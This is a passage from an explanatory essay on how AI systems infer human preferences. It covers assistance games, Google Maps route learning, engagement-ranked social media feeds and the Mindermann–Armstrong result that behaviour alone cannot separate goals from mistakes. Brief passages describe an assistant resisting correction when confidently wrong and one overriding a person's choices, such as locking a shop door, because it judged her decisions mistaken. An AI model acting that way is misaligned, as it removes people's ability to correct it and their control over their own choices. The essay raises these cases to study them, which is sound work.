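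Defenders of assistance games reply that an assistant that has correctly learned what people want doesn't need to defer to them, any more than the car needs to obey the toddler. If it has learned the wrong thing, its prior or its human model is wrong, and researchers should fix that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a robot may know someone's preferences exactly and still not know a fact about the world that she knows, which would be another reason to listen to her.

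The defenders are right about where the fault lies, but people want an off switch for when the designers got the prior or the human model wrong and didn't notice. The assistant also listens partly because the person knows facts it lacks, and that reason fades as the assistant comes to know more than the person. An assistance game still gives a better incentive than a fixed reward function, because the assistant starts out with a reason to accept correction. But that reason is weakest when the assistant is confidently wrong, so an assistance game can't replace an off switch that works whatever the assistant believes.

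### Treating a move as a signal

The way an assistant interprets people also affects how easily they can correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a game in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds the third and the robot adds the fourth. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

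Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.25 for the wide shape, which is the one the person wants. She places a block at the side. A literal robot assumes that she chooses as if she were building alone. Someone who wants the wide shape would always make this move, and someone who wants the tall one would make it half the time. The probability of the wide shape rises to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

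This is still below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had started on top, the robot would have put its block at the side, with the same result. If the robot's initial probability for the tall shape is above two-thirds, she can't get the wide one, no matter how rational the robot thinks she is.

A *pragmatic* robot assumes that she considers how a literal robot would interpret her move. If she wanted the tall shape, she would start on top, because only that move would make a literal robot certain of her goal. If she places a block at the side instead, the pragmatic robot concludes that she wants the wide shape, even if it had thought that shape very unlikely. This works only if the imagined literal robot is slightly random. If it always built the shape it thought more likely, it would complete the tall shape after either move, and she would have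 no reason to prefer either move.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible result when every goal has its own signal and signalling has no downside for the person. Few games meet both conditions, and Minecraft can't, because 20,000 actions can't provide separate signals for 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. They also tested the method by calculation, with idealised players.

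Real people may not send the signal. Suppose that 10% of people want the wide shape, and that those who want the tall one start with either block at random. A literal robot that knows these proportions always builds the tall shape and is wrong 10% of the time. The pragmatic robot misreads everyone who wants the tall shape but starts at the side, so it is wrong 45% of the time. Critics consider pragmatic robots too sensitive to assumptions about people. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that such a robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control, even if the assumptions are inaccurate. In this example, the pragmatic robot could build the right shape every time, but only if people who want the tall shape learned not to start at the side.

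An assistant that serves several people also has to decide whose corrections to accept. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that people who want different things may have a reason to mislead the robot about their preferences, as voters sometimes do. They study a game in which each person first chooses among several options while the robot observes, and the robot then tries to maximise everyone's total reward. Anyone who pretends to prefer a worse option gets less reward from their own choices in the first stage, which makes lying less attractive.

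## Learning from millions of people: driving routes and social media feeds

An assistant in Minecraft learns about one person at a time, and that person knows it is there to help. Google Maps and social media feeds learn from millions of people who are just driving somewhere or passing the time. Both rely on what economists call *revealed preference*, which is what people's actions suggest they want. *Stated preference* is what people say they want when asked. Revealed preference has worked fairly well for routes, but for feeds it can differ a lot from stated preference.

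### Planning on a known road network

People don't always take the fastest route, because they also care about distance, hills, safety, scenery and the condition of the road. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) uses the routes people took to infer how they weigh these factors.

The road map supplies the world model, so the program doesn't have to learn one. Each road segment is a state, and each turn is an action that leads to a known next segment. Until drivers reach their destination, they receive a negative reward for each segment, which depends on features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface and speed limit. Drivers have also typed in their destination, so the program, unlike the observer of the commuter, doesn't have to infer the goal. It only has to infer which roads people prefer on the way.

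Copying drivers directly would be impractical at this scale, because a policy has to give the probability of each turn for every combination of location and destination. With 200 million road segments, there are up to 4 × 10¹⁶ combinations. A reward function needs only one number per turn, whatever the destination. Google can calculate these numbers in advance and use a fast search algorithm to find the best route when someone asks for directions.

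The data came from trips that users took with navigation switched on over two weeks. Barnes and colleagues used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for testing, after removing loops, unusually long trips and trips with poor GPS signals. The average car trip was 9.7 km long and covered about 100 road segments.

### How many alternatives to consider

The program has to plan again each time it adjusts the rewards, which takes a lot of computation on a map of this size. The amount depends on which alternative routes the human model includes.

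Suppose a driver comes to a junction. If she turns left, there is one route to her destination, which takes 10 minutes. If she turns right, the road later forks into two routes of 10.5 minutes each. Let every minute cost 1, with β = 1. Three older methods give different probabilities that she turns left:

| Assumption about the driver | Probability of turning left |
|---|---|
| She always takes the best route | 1 |
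| Boltzmann rule, comparing the best route after each turn | 0.62 |
| Every possible route counts | 0.45 |

In the last row, a right turn is more likely because it leads to two reasonable routes. This approach, *maximum entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, works well with noisy human behaviour but takes much more computation than finding a single best route.

Barnes and colleagues combine the two in a method called Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP). It counts every route for the first H steps and assumes the best route after that. Setting H to 0, 1 or infinity gives the three older methods. In the example, RHIP would give a left turn a probability of 0.45 if the fork is within H steps and 0.62 if it is further away. Training works as follows:

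1. Use the current rewards to find the best route to the destination from every road segment.
2. Work backwards for H steps to calculate the probability of each turn.
3. Simulate where the model would drive from points along a recorded trip, and compare this with where the driver went.
4. Raise the rewards of roads that the driver used more than the model did, and lower the rewards of roads that she used less.

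The best setting was H = 10, which trained 70% faster than maximum entropy and was slightly more accurate. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may also consider many routes nearby and only approximate the rest. This resembles the limited-budget planner in the game with keys and gems, but the difference in accuracy is too small to be strong evidence of how drivers think.

### How well the routes matched

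The main measure is how often the suggested route exactly matches the one the driver took. The table compares the learned rewards with two baselines: the fastest route, and the fastest route with penalties that engineers set by hand for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. All the learned versions in the table use the same detailed reward function.

| Method | Cars, nine cities | Two-wheelers, nine cities | Cars, worldwide |
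|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% | 38.9% |
| Fastest route with penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.8% |
| Learned, best route only (H = 0) | 46.8% | 52.2% | – |
| Learned, Boltzmann rule (H = 1) | 49.9% | 55.5% | – |
| Learned, maximum entropy (H = ∞) | 50.1% | 54.9% | – |
| Learned, RHIP | 50.3% | 55.6% | 49.6% |

Worldwide, exact matches for cars rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. Google Research's *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* describes the result as a 16–24% relative improvement in the global match rate. The 16% is the worldwide figure for cars, but the 24% is for mopeds and scooters in the nine test cities only, because data on them wasn't available everywhere.

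Half of the suggested routes still differ from the driver's, though often not by much. The worldwide improvement was smaller when measured by the share of road segments the two routes have in common, which rose from 69% to 72%.

RHIP's lead over the older methods is tiny. Barnes and colleagues call it statistically significant, but the p-values are 0.051 for cars and 0.122 for two-wheelers, and most researchers want a value below 0.05. Giving each road segment its own adjustment to the reward raised accuracy for cars from 46.3% to 50.3%, which was more than half of the improvement over the hand-set penalties.

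Some of these adjustments compensate for errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road, so the program gave it a large bonus. In Spokane, the program gave a large penalty to a stretch that the map showed as drivable but was blocked by posts. The directions improved in both places, but the program compensated for the map's errors by changing its estimate of what people want. The reward function therefore mixes drivers' preferences with errors in the world model, and we can't separate them by looking at the numbers.

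The drivers were also using navigation, so some presumably took a route because the app had suggested it. A match is therefore weaker evidence that they wanted that route. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the program will learn some rewards that don't reflect people's true preferences, even after careful data cleaning.

### A feed that predicts reactions

According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, users of Twitter, now called X, create about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred. So the platform selects a set of candidate posts for each user and then ranks them.

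In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would retweet, reply, or linger on the tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes this as optimising for revealed preferences, because the algorithm treated engagement as a sign that the user wanted to see the tweet.

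This kind of ranking algorithm predicts whether the user will reply, and it counts a furious reply as much as a grateful one. It isn't model-based reinforcement learning, because it doesn't plan with a world model or infer the user's goals. Feeds are still useful evidence because they show what can happen when a system treats people's behaviour as a sign of what they value.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

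Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking in February 2023 with 806 users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Comparing the two sets separates the algorithm's effect from the effect of people's choices about whom to follow.

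Participants saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If a tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about their own political opponents. The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations, as reported in Milli and colleagues' preprint.

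| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility in political tweets | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers want such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Readers want such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Overall, people liked the algorithm's selection very slightly better than the most recent tweets. The only exception was political tweets, where the algorithm chose angrier and more hostile ones that people wanted less than the most recent ones. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent was a poor guide to whether they wanted the political tweets.

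The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and rating twenty tweets one by one is different from scrolling past them. GPT-4's ratings of the tweets' emotions and politics gave broadly similar results, so the participants' own politics are less likely to have produced the pattern.

### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by whether that person had said they wanted to see similar ones, and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's selection, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

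However, the new feed became less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. It became less hostile because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. It also didn't significantly change how people felt about either side. If a platform gives people what they ask for, they may therefore see more of what they already agree with.

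A small change to how the feed broke ties seemed to help. The researchers had first chosen at random among tweets with the same rating. When they favoured tweets without hostility instead, hostile content fell sharply and the feed didn't increase people's exposure to their own side. But this adds a goal chosen by the researchers, so the feed no longer follows stated preferences alone.

Each person's feed was re-ranked from only twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement, so few may have been civil tweets from the other side. A platform could draw on many more tweets. The re-ranking was also simulated, and nobody used the new feed for any length of time.

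### Likes, reposts and replies

Some kinds of engagement may be better evidence of people's values than others. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. They asked these users about their values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts.

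People tended to follow accounts whose posts expressed their own values (average correlation 0.30). The algorithm tended to promote posts that expressed other values (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Replies may be part of the reason. Posts that people liked or reposted tended to match their values, but the posts they replied to matched only weakly for Republicans and not at all for Democrats. People often reply to disagree. Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like, so someone who argues with posts she dislikes may get more of them.

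Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people. But if they are right, the platform could learn much more about people's values from the same behaviour by interpreting replies differently.

### When more engagement means less welfare

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips, so the host refills the bowl. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping someone would take the chips away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

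Their mathematical model divides a user into an impulsive self, which reacts to each post, and a considered self, which thinks ahead. The considered self decides whether to open the app, and its preferences count as what the person really wants. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of a post to the considered self while she is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could be doing.
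- q is the probability, after each post, that she still wants more.
- p is the probability that a post makes her look at the next one on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *moreishness*.

On average, she sees 1/(1 − q) posts before she has had enough, and each is worth v − W to her. Impulse then keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) posts. She gets nothing from these and loses W on each. The expected length of a visit and her expected welfare are therefore

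length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If her welfare would be negative, she doesn't open the app. As an example, let v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Posts per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |
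| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits would record the same increase, from five posts to nine, in the third and last rows, even though the user's welfare falls from 5 to 1 in one case and rises to 9 in the other. The fourth row shows another familiar pattern, in which engagement keeps rising until the user suddenly quits.

Moreish posts may also be more enjoyable, so they aren't always bad for her. If v = 2 + p, her welfare climbs from 5 to about 6.5 as p rises to 0.55, and engagement is a good guide to her welfare up to that point. After that, her welfare falls while visits keep getting longer, until they peak at 14.5 posts when p is about 0.9 and her welfare is zero.

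Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best content or hold her interest for longer with less value per post. A series of long instructional videos does the latter when one short video would have been enough. They also prove that maximising engagement is nearly ideal if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value.

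The platform in this model is designed only to make its users happy, but it still harms them because it misinterprets their behaviour. Real platforms also sell advertising, which gives them another reason to want long visits. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) describes an experiment in which reducing the toxicity of what people saw cut their daily time on Facebook by about 9% and reduced the number of adverts they saw and clicked.

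The model shows that engagement and welfare can diverge, but not how often they do, and this work does not measure p for a real feed. The model also assumes that welfare depends on what the considered self prefers. A user might reasonably object that an evening of silly videos was exactly what she wanted.

### Why routes are better evidence than clicks

A driver has usually decided where to go before she opens the map, and every route it offers gets her there. She chooses mostly by time and comfort, and would probably give the same reasons the next day. The program's assumption that she is pursuing a goal she endorses, and sometimes makes mistakes, is therefore roughly right. Someone scrolling through a feed often has no particular goal. She may click out of curiosity or anger, and the click alone doesn't show whether she is glad she did.

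Drivers and social media users also differ in the options they can choose from. Barnes and colleagues decided against having their program choose among the five or so routes that Google Maps already offered, because the route the driver took was often not among them. A driver can ignore the directions, and the program can then learn from a route it didn't suggest. But a social media user can't click on a post that the feed leaves out, so the platform gets no direct evidence of whether she would have preferred it.

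A feed can also change the preferences it is meant to learn. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that using X's algorithmic feed for seven weeks made users' opinions more conservative.

The two systems differ in degree. Navigation influences the routes people take, and many likes and reposts express what people value. But a feed mostly lacks a second source of evidence to show which clicks reflect what people value. Surveys could provide one. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how satisfied they are after a visit and comparing their answers with how long they stayed. If satisfaction rises with the length of the visit and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish.

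Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already predict users' survey answers and use them in ranking, and that this can make users more likely to stay. But people answer surveys far less often than they click, so ranking still relies mostly on engagement. Economists also have reason to distrust surveys, because people may give the answer they think is expected, or say they want one thing and keep choosing another.

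Platforms can also change the ranking and ask users how they feel about it. Northwestern University (2026) describes a test of a feed that showed fewer posts from extremely active users and fewer posts likely to be toxic. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. People saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform about as much as before.

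## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

A social media user who is still scrolling at midnight may be enjoying herself, or she may have meant to stop an hour ago. Her clicks look the same either way. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), showed that an observer can't learn what people want, however long it watches, if it assumes nothing about how they turn their wishes into actions.

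### Four explanations of a slice of cake

Mindermann and Armstrong divide a person into two parts. Her reward function R represents what she wants. Her *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all her skills, biases and bad habits. The result is her policy π:

p(R) = π

The observer sees only π. Mindermann and Armstrong make its task as easy as possible by assuming that it already knows how the world works and the whole policy, meaning what she would do in every situation. It can then predict everything she does, so more observation would add nothing.

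Suppose a woman on a diet always eats the cake in her fridge instead of the apple. The table gives four explanations, with invented values.

| Explanation | Value of cake | Value of apple | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 1 | 0 | Takes the best option | More cake |
| Perverse planner | −1 | 0 | Takes the worst option | No cake |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Eats cake whatever she wants | Nothing |
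| Tempted dieter | 2 | 3, but later | Counts later benefits at half their value | Cake kept out of sight |

All four explanations predict the same behaviour, though most people would choose the tempted dieter, for whom the apple counts as only 1.5 when the cake is in front of her. An assistant that chose the wrong explanation could do the opposite of what she needs.

The first three explanations can fit any behaviour. A perfect planner does exactly what a person does if its reward function gives 1 to her action in each situation and 0 to every other action. If we reverse the sign of every reward, a planner that always chooses the worst option behaves the same way. An agent that acts purely from habit can also match her behaviour, whatever its rewards are.

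The example of the creature of habit also proves the theorem. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore its reward function and always follow the same policy. The woman's behaviour is therefore compatible with any goal, including making herself miserable.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the observer is missing a prior. The likelihood of a policy given a reward function is

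P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R,p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all possible planners. The observer of the commuter could calculate this because it assumed that she was Boltzmann-rational, which put the whole prior on one kind of planner. Without P(p), the likelihood is undefined. Mindermann and Armstrong compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. A narrower ambiguity remains even when the observer knows how someone plans, but watching her in more environments can reduce it.

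### What an assistant could lose

*Regret* is the difference between the reward an assistant could have earned and the reward it did earn. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a result Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret. Since every reward function fits the person's behaviour, the assistant can't rule out that reward function.

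For example, suppose an assistant shops for the dieter and has to decide whether to buy cake. A day with cake is worth either 1 or −1 to her, and a day without cake is worth the opposite. If the assistant buys cake every day and she would rather have none, its regret is 2 per day, the largest possible. If it buys cake on alternate days, its average reward is 0 and its regret is 1 per day in both cases, which is the lowest worst-case regret any plan can achieve.

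This is a worst-case result, so a typical assistant may do better, but behaviour alone can't give an assistant a stronger guarantee.

### Why simplicity does not help

Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that a preference for simple hypotheses is not enough to rule out the perverse planner. Many other learning problems also have no solution without some assumption, but a preference for simplicity is often enough for those. ROTE, for instance, generates programs to predict people and gives shorter ones a higher initial probability.

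They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. The argument has four steps:

1. Any explanation that fits the woman's behaviour also generates it, because we can run the planner on the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
2. Take that shortest program and add the instruction "do this, whatever the rewards are". This gives the creature of habit.
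3. Add "doing this is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0; take the best option" instead, and the result is the perfect planner. Reversing the signs gives the perverse one. Each explanation is only a few instructions longer than the program for her behaviour, so all three are among the simplest possible.
4. Take any sensible explanation, such as the tempted dieter, and reverse the signs in both its planner and its reward function. It predicts the same behaviour, is about equally simple, and has her wanting the opposite.

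In the first step, the shortest program for her behaviour doesn't have to list everything she does. It can use the same regularity as the shorter explanation "she wants to be healthy but gives in to temptation". The program might calculate what a tempted dieter would do, and the second step then only adds the claim that she wants none of it. A preference for simplicity can lead to a good description of her behaviour, but it can't determine which part of that description is her goal.

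Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that sensible explanations are considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. One example is anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers affect people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to include the size of the bias in each case, while an explanation that uses the perfect planner can leave this out because that planner never makes mistakes.

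If they are right, the sensible explanation has a much lower prior probability. Suppose it is 100 bits longer than the explanation that treats the person as a creature of habit. Under a prior that halves the probability with every extra bit, the sensible explanation is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times less probable. Both explanations fit the behaviour perfectly, so no observation of behaviour will change those odds.

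### How strong the argument is

The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is only a conjecture, because nobody can define "sensible" precisely enough to prove it. Mindermann and Armstrong support it with evidence that people disagree about what is rational. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour differently, and people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. A particular judgement of someone's rationality therefore seems to contain information that isn't in their behaviour. Even if the conjecture is false, the fourth step holds, and simplicity still can't separate what someone wants from its opposite.

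The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the single character 0 and every other explanation is very long. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by assuming that operations like reversing a sign or running a planner need only short programs. They don't set a limit for "short" and require only that the length seem low enough intuitively.

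The longer version of the paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), considers other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because the creature-of-habit explanation takes about as long to compute as the behaviour itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, since each degenerate explanation makes one of them trivial. Requiring both to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate explanations, but would still allow mixtures of them.

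NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, published its three reviews. One reviewer praised it highly. Another objected that it made strong claims without human data, and that existing methods perform well enough despite the ambiguity. The third thought the first result was essentially the one Everitt and colleagues had already proved. This reviewer also found the assumptions about complexity too strong, partly because "among the simplest" could cover a huge number of explanations if the allowance for extra instructions was large. The authors' reply mostly satisfied this reviewer about complexity, but not about whether the first result was new.

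The theorem can be proved without human data, but in practice the methods that perform well all make assumptions about how people plan. The theorem doesn't show that those assumptions are bad, only that support for them has to come from something other than the behaviour they are used to interpret.

### Looking inside the planner

Mindermann and Armstrong propose adding what they call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. An agent can't get these from observation, but a few simple ones might be enough for it to infer the rest from data.

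One possibility is to look at how a person reaches her decisions. In an example from the longer version, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he is playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call fits both reward functions, although they are exact opposites in this situation.

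If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But we would have to trust that a variable named "cards" represents the cards, and a human brain has no such labels. Reading the planner would therefore replace an assumption about behaviour with one about what parts of the brain represent.

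### Writing known biases into the human model

Another remedy is to model mistakes that psychologists already know about. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55). But $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days (3.4 against 3.2), so a person who prefers the $110 a month ahead switches to the $100 as the day approaches.

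In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to a nearer branch of the shop. The model therefore infers that she preferred the café and didn't foresee the temptation. Beth has the same tastes but knows her weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The model infers preferences, beliefs and the strength of discounting together. After three walks in which someone ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, it gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% chose the café. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement with the model, but 27 people against 23 is close to an even split. (The paper gives a 95% margin of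 7 points, which appears to be one standard error. The margin for 50 people is about 14.)

This method can separate goals from mistakes only because its designers decided that discounting is a mistake. Someone could reply that a doughnut within reach is exactly what Alice wants, and observing more of her walks would not disprove this. Kleinberg and colleagues made a similar choice when they counted only the considered self's preferences as real.

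That choice also affects how much an assistant respects Alice's decisions. In the longer version of their paper, Mindermann and Armstrong point out that if a person plans imperfectly, an agent that maximises her inferred reward would gain by taking control from her. An assistant that is sure Alice's doughnuts are a mistake has a reason to lock the shop door. The inferred reward function doesn't include her interest in deciding for herself unless somebody adds it.

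Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early and works late into the night, but misses the deadline because she underestimated how long it would take. An observer that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing at night and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

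When the observer knows the bias, it can learn more than it would from a rational person. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational walker stays away whichever reward she prefers, so her path doesn't show which one that is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the one she values more.

Any list of biases may be incomplete, so *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests replacing the list with a single principle, *resource rationality*, which says that people make sensible use of limited time and computation, like the limited-budget planner in the game with keys and gems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this principle may avoid the problem in the theorem, since it favours explanations in which behaviour makes sense over those that are merely short.

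It would make the perverse planner improbable, because working hard to get the worst result isn't a sensible use of effort. But this is itself a normative assumption, so it applies Mindermann and Armstrong's remedy rather than refuting their theorem. They considered the idea in 2018 and thought it extremely difficult to carry out. They also objected that explaining biases as efficient in our ancestors' environment would roughly equate human goals with evolution's.

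### Learning biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn a person's biases along with her rewards. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, using 8,000 examples of behaviour in small grid worlds. The demonstrators were 12 kinds of simulated agent, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones.

The theorem rules out learning both parts without assumptions, so the researchers added some. Every version assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. One version was also given the true rewards for 7,000 of the examples. Another assumed that demonstrators are close to optimal, and started training from a planner that imitated an optimal agent. The table shows how much of the possible reward an optimal planner would earn by planning with the inferred rewards, and how often each version predicted demonstrators'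 actions in new grids.

| Version | Reward earned, average | Actions predicted, range over demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal demonstrator | 67% | 54–62% |
| Assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 80% | 54–63% |
| Learns the planner, knows some rewards | 90% | 55–63% |
| Learns the planner, starts near optimal | 86% | 56–64% |
| Learns the planner, no starting point | 3% | 62–73% |

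The last row shows the theorem in practice. Without the assumption that people are roughly competent, the program predicted actions better than any other version but learned almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted. Good predictions therefore don't show that a program has inferred the right goals.

The two versions that combined learning with an extra assumption did best, but the neural network approximated an exact planner poorly. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact model of it recovered 98% of the reward, while the learned planners recovered about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Better networks could reduce the loss, but the method would still need the assumptions.

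Those assumptions may not hold for real people, whom the experiments didn't include. Someone may plan her route to work well but plan badly for deadlines. The researchers would also first have to find out a person's true rewards on some tasks, presumably by asking her.

### Asking people, and labelling their values

If the dieter says that she is trying to lose weight, her statement is also behaviour, and the theorem covers it because a complete policy includes everything she would say. The statement is equally consistent with wanting to be slimmer and with wanting her friends to think she is trying. To infer her goal from it, the assistant must assume that she knows what she wants and reports it honestly, or at least that what she says when calm is closer to her values than what she does in front of the fridge.

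This assumption is often reasonable, and many people would accept it about themselves. But people's answers aren't always stable. Mindermann and Armstrong describe people who changed their view of what was rational after hearing an argument. An assistant that relies on stated judgements therefore needs a rule for which one to believe when two conflict.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses more structured statements. The method starts with a list of named values, such as efficiency and sustainability. Experts compare pairs of options on one value at a time, and a program learns from these comparisons to score any option on each value. The program then infers from a person's choices how much weight she gives each value.

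In one example, a short route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so she takes the motorway. From that choice, an observer can infer that she gives efficiency less than 2.7 times the weight of sustainability.

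The labels solve part of the problem. Experts have said what counts as efficient, and the method allows no negative weights, so it rules out a driver who wants to waste time and fuel. But the method assumes that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value, that values combine as a weighted sum, and that drivers choose rationally based on their values. A driver who takes the motorway because she missed her exit would look like someone who cares about fuel. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method only in two simulations, one about firefighting and one based on Shanghai's roads, and plan to check how well it describes real decisions.

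### Values that do not fit a reward function

All these remedies look for the right reward function, but people may not have one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the wish to keep a promise doesn't fit easily into an ordinary reward function, for the same reason that the cleaner's duty in the orchard doesn't. A function that scores whole histories could represent this wish, but it would also allow explanations such as "she wanted to buy exactly ten apples and then two oranges".

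Some options may also have no common measure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure country without political freedom. She may prefer neither without valuing them equally. If she valued them equally, an extra $100 a year in one country would make her prefer it, and for many people it wouldn't. A reward function gives each country a number, so it must rank one higher or rank them equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations.

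Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences come from reasons. The dieter may compare cake and apple by pleasure, by health, and by whether refusing the cake would hurt the friend who baked it. The researchers propose modelling this in three stages: she evaluates the options on each value, weighs the values against each other where possible, and then decides. An assistant that knew what she means by "healthy" could predict her choices about food that neither of them has seen before.

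But this model has more hidden parts than a planner and a reward function, so there are even more ways to explain why someone chose a slice of cake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may not reveal the concepts behind them. They suggest taking approximate meanings from language models, which have learned how people use words like "healthy" and "honest". This is a promising source of shared human assumptions, but the 2024 paper only proposes it.

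Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, goes further and argues that no fixed formal description of human values is enough for increasingly autonomous AI. His reasons are Hume's gap between facts and values, Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure, and the way AI changes the world its designers had in mind when they described those values. He points out that an assistance game lets the assistant be unsure which utility function a person has, but not whether she has one.

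Spizzirri rejects the reply that an agent could keep several values separate, because it must eventually choose one action and so must weigh them somehow. This argument proves less than he suggests. The woman deciding whether to emigrate also has to choose, and we don't conclude that her values were useless to her. An assistant that recognises when the values in a choice have no common measure can leave the choice to her, although Spizzirri is right that it can't do this for every decision.

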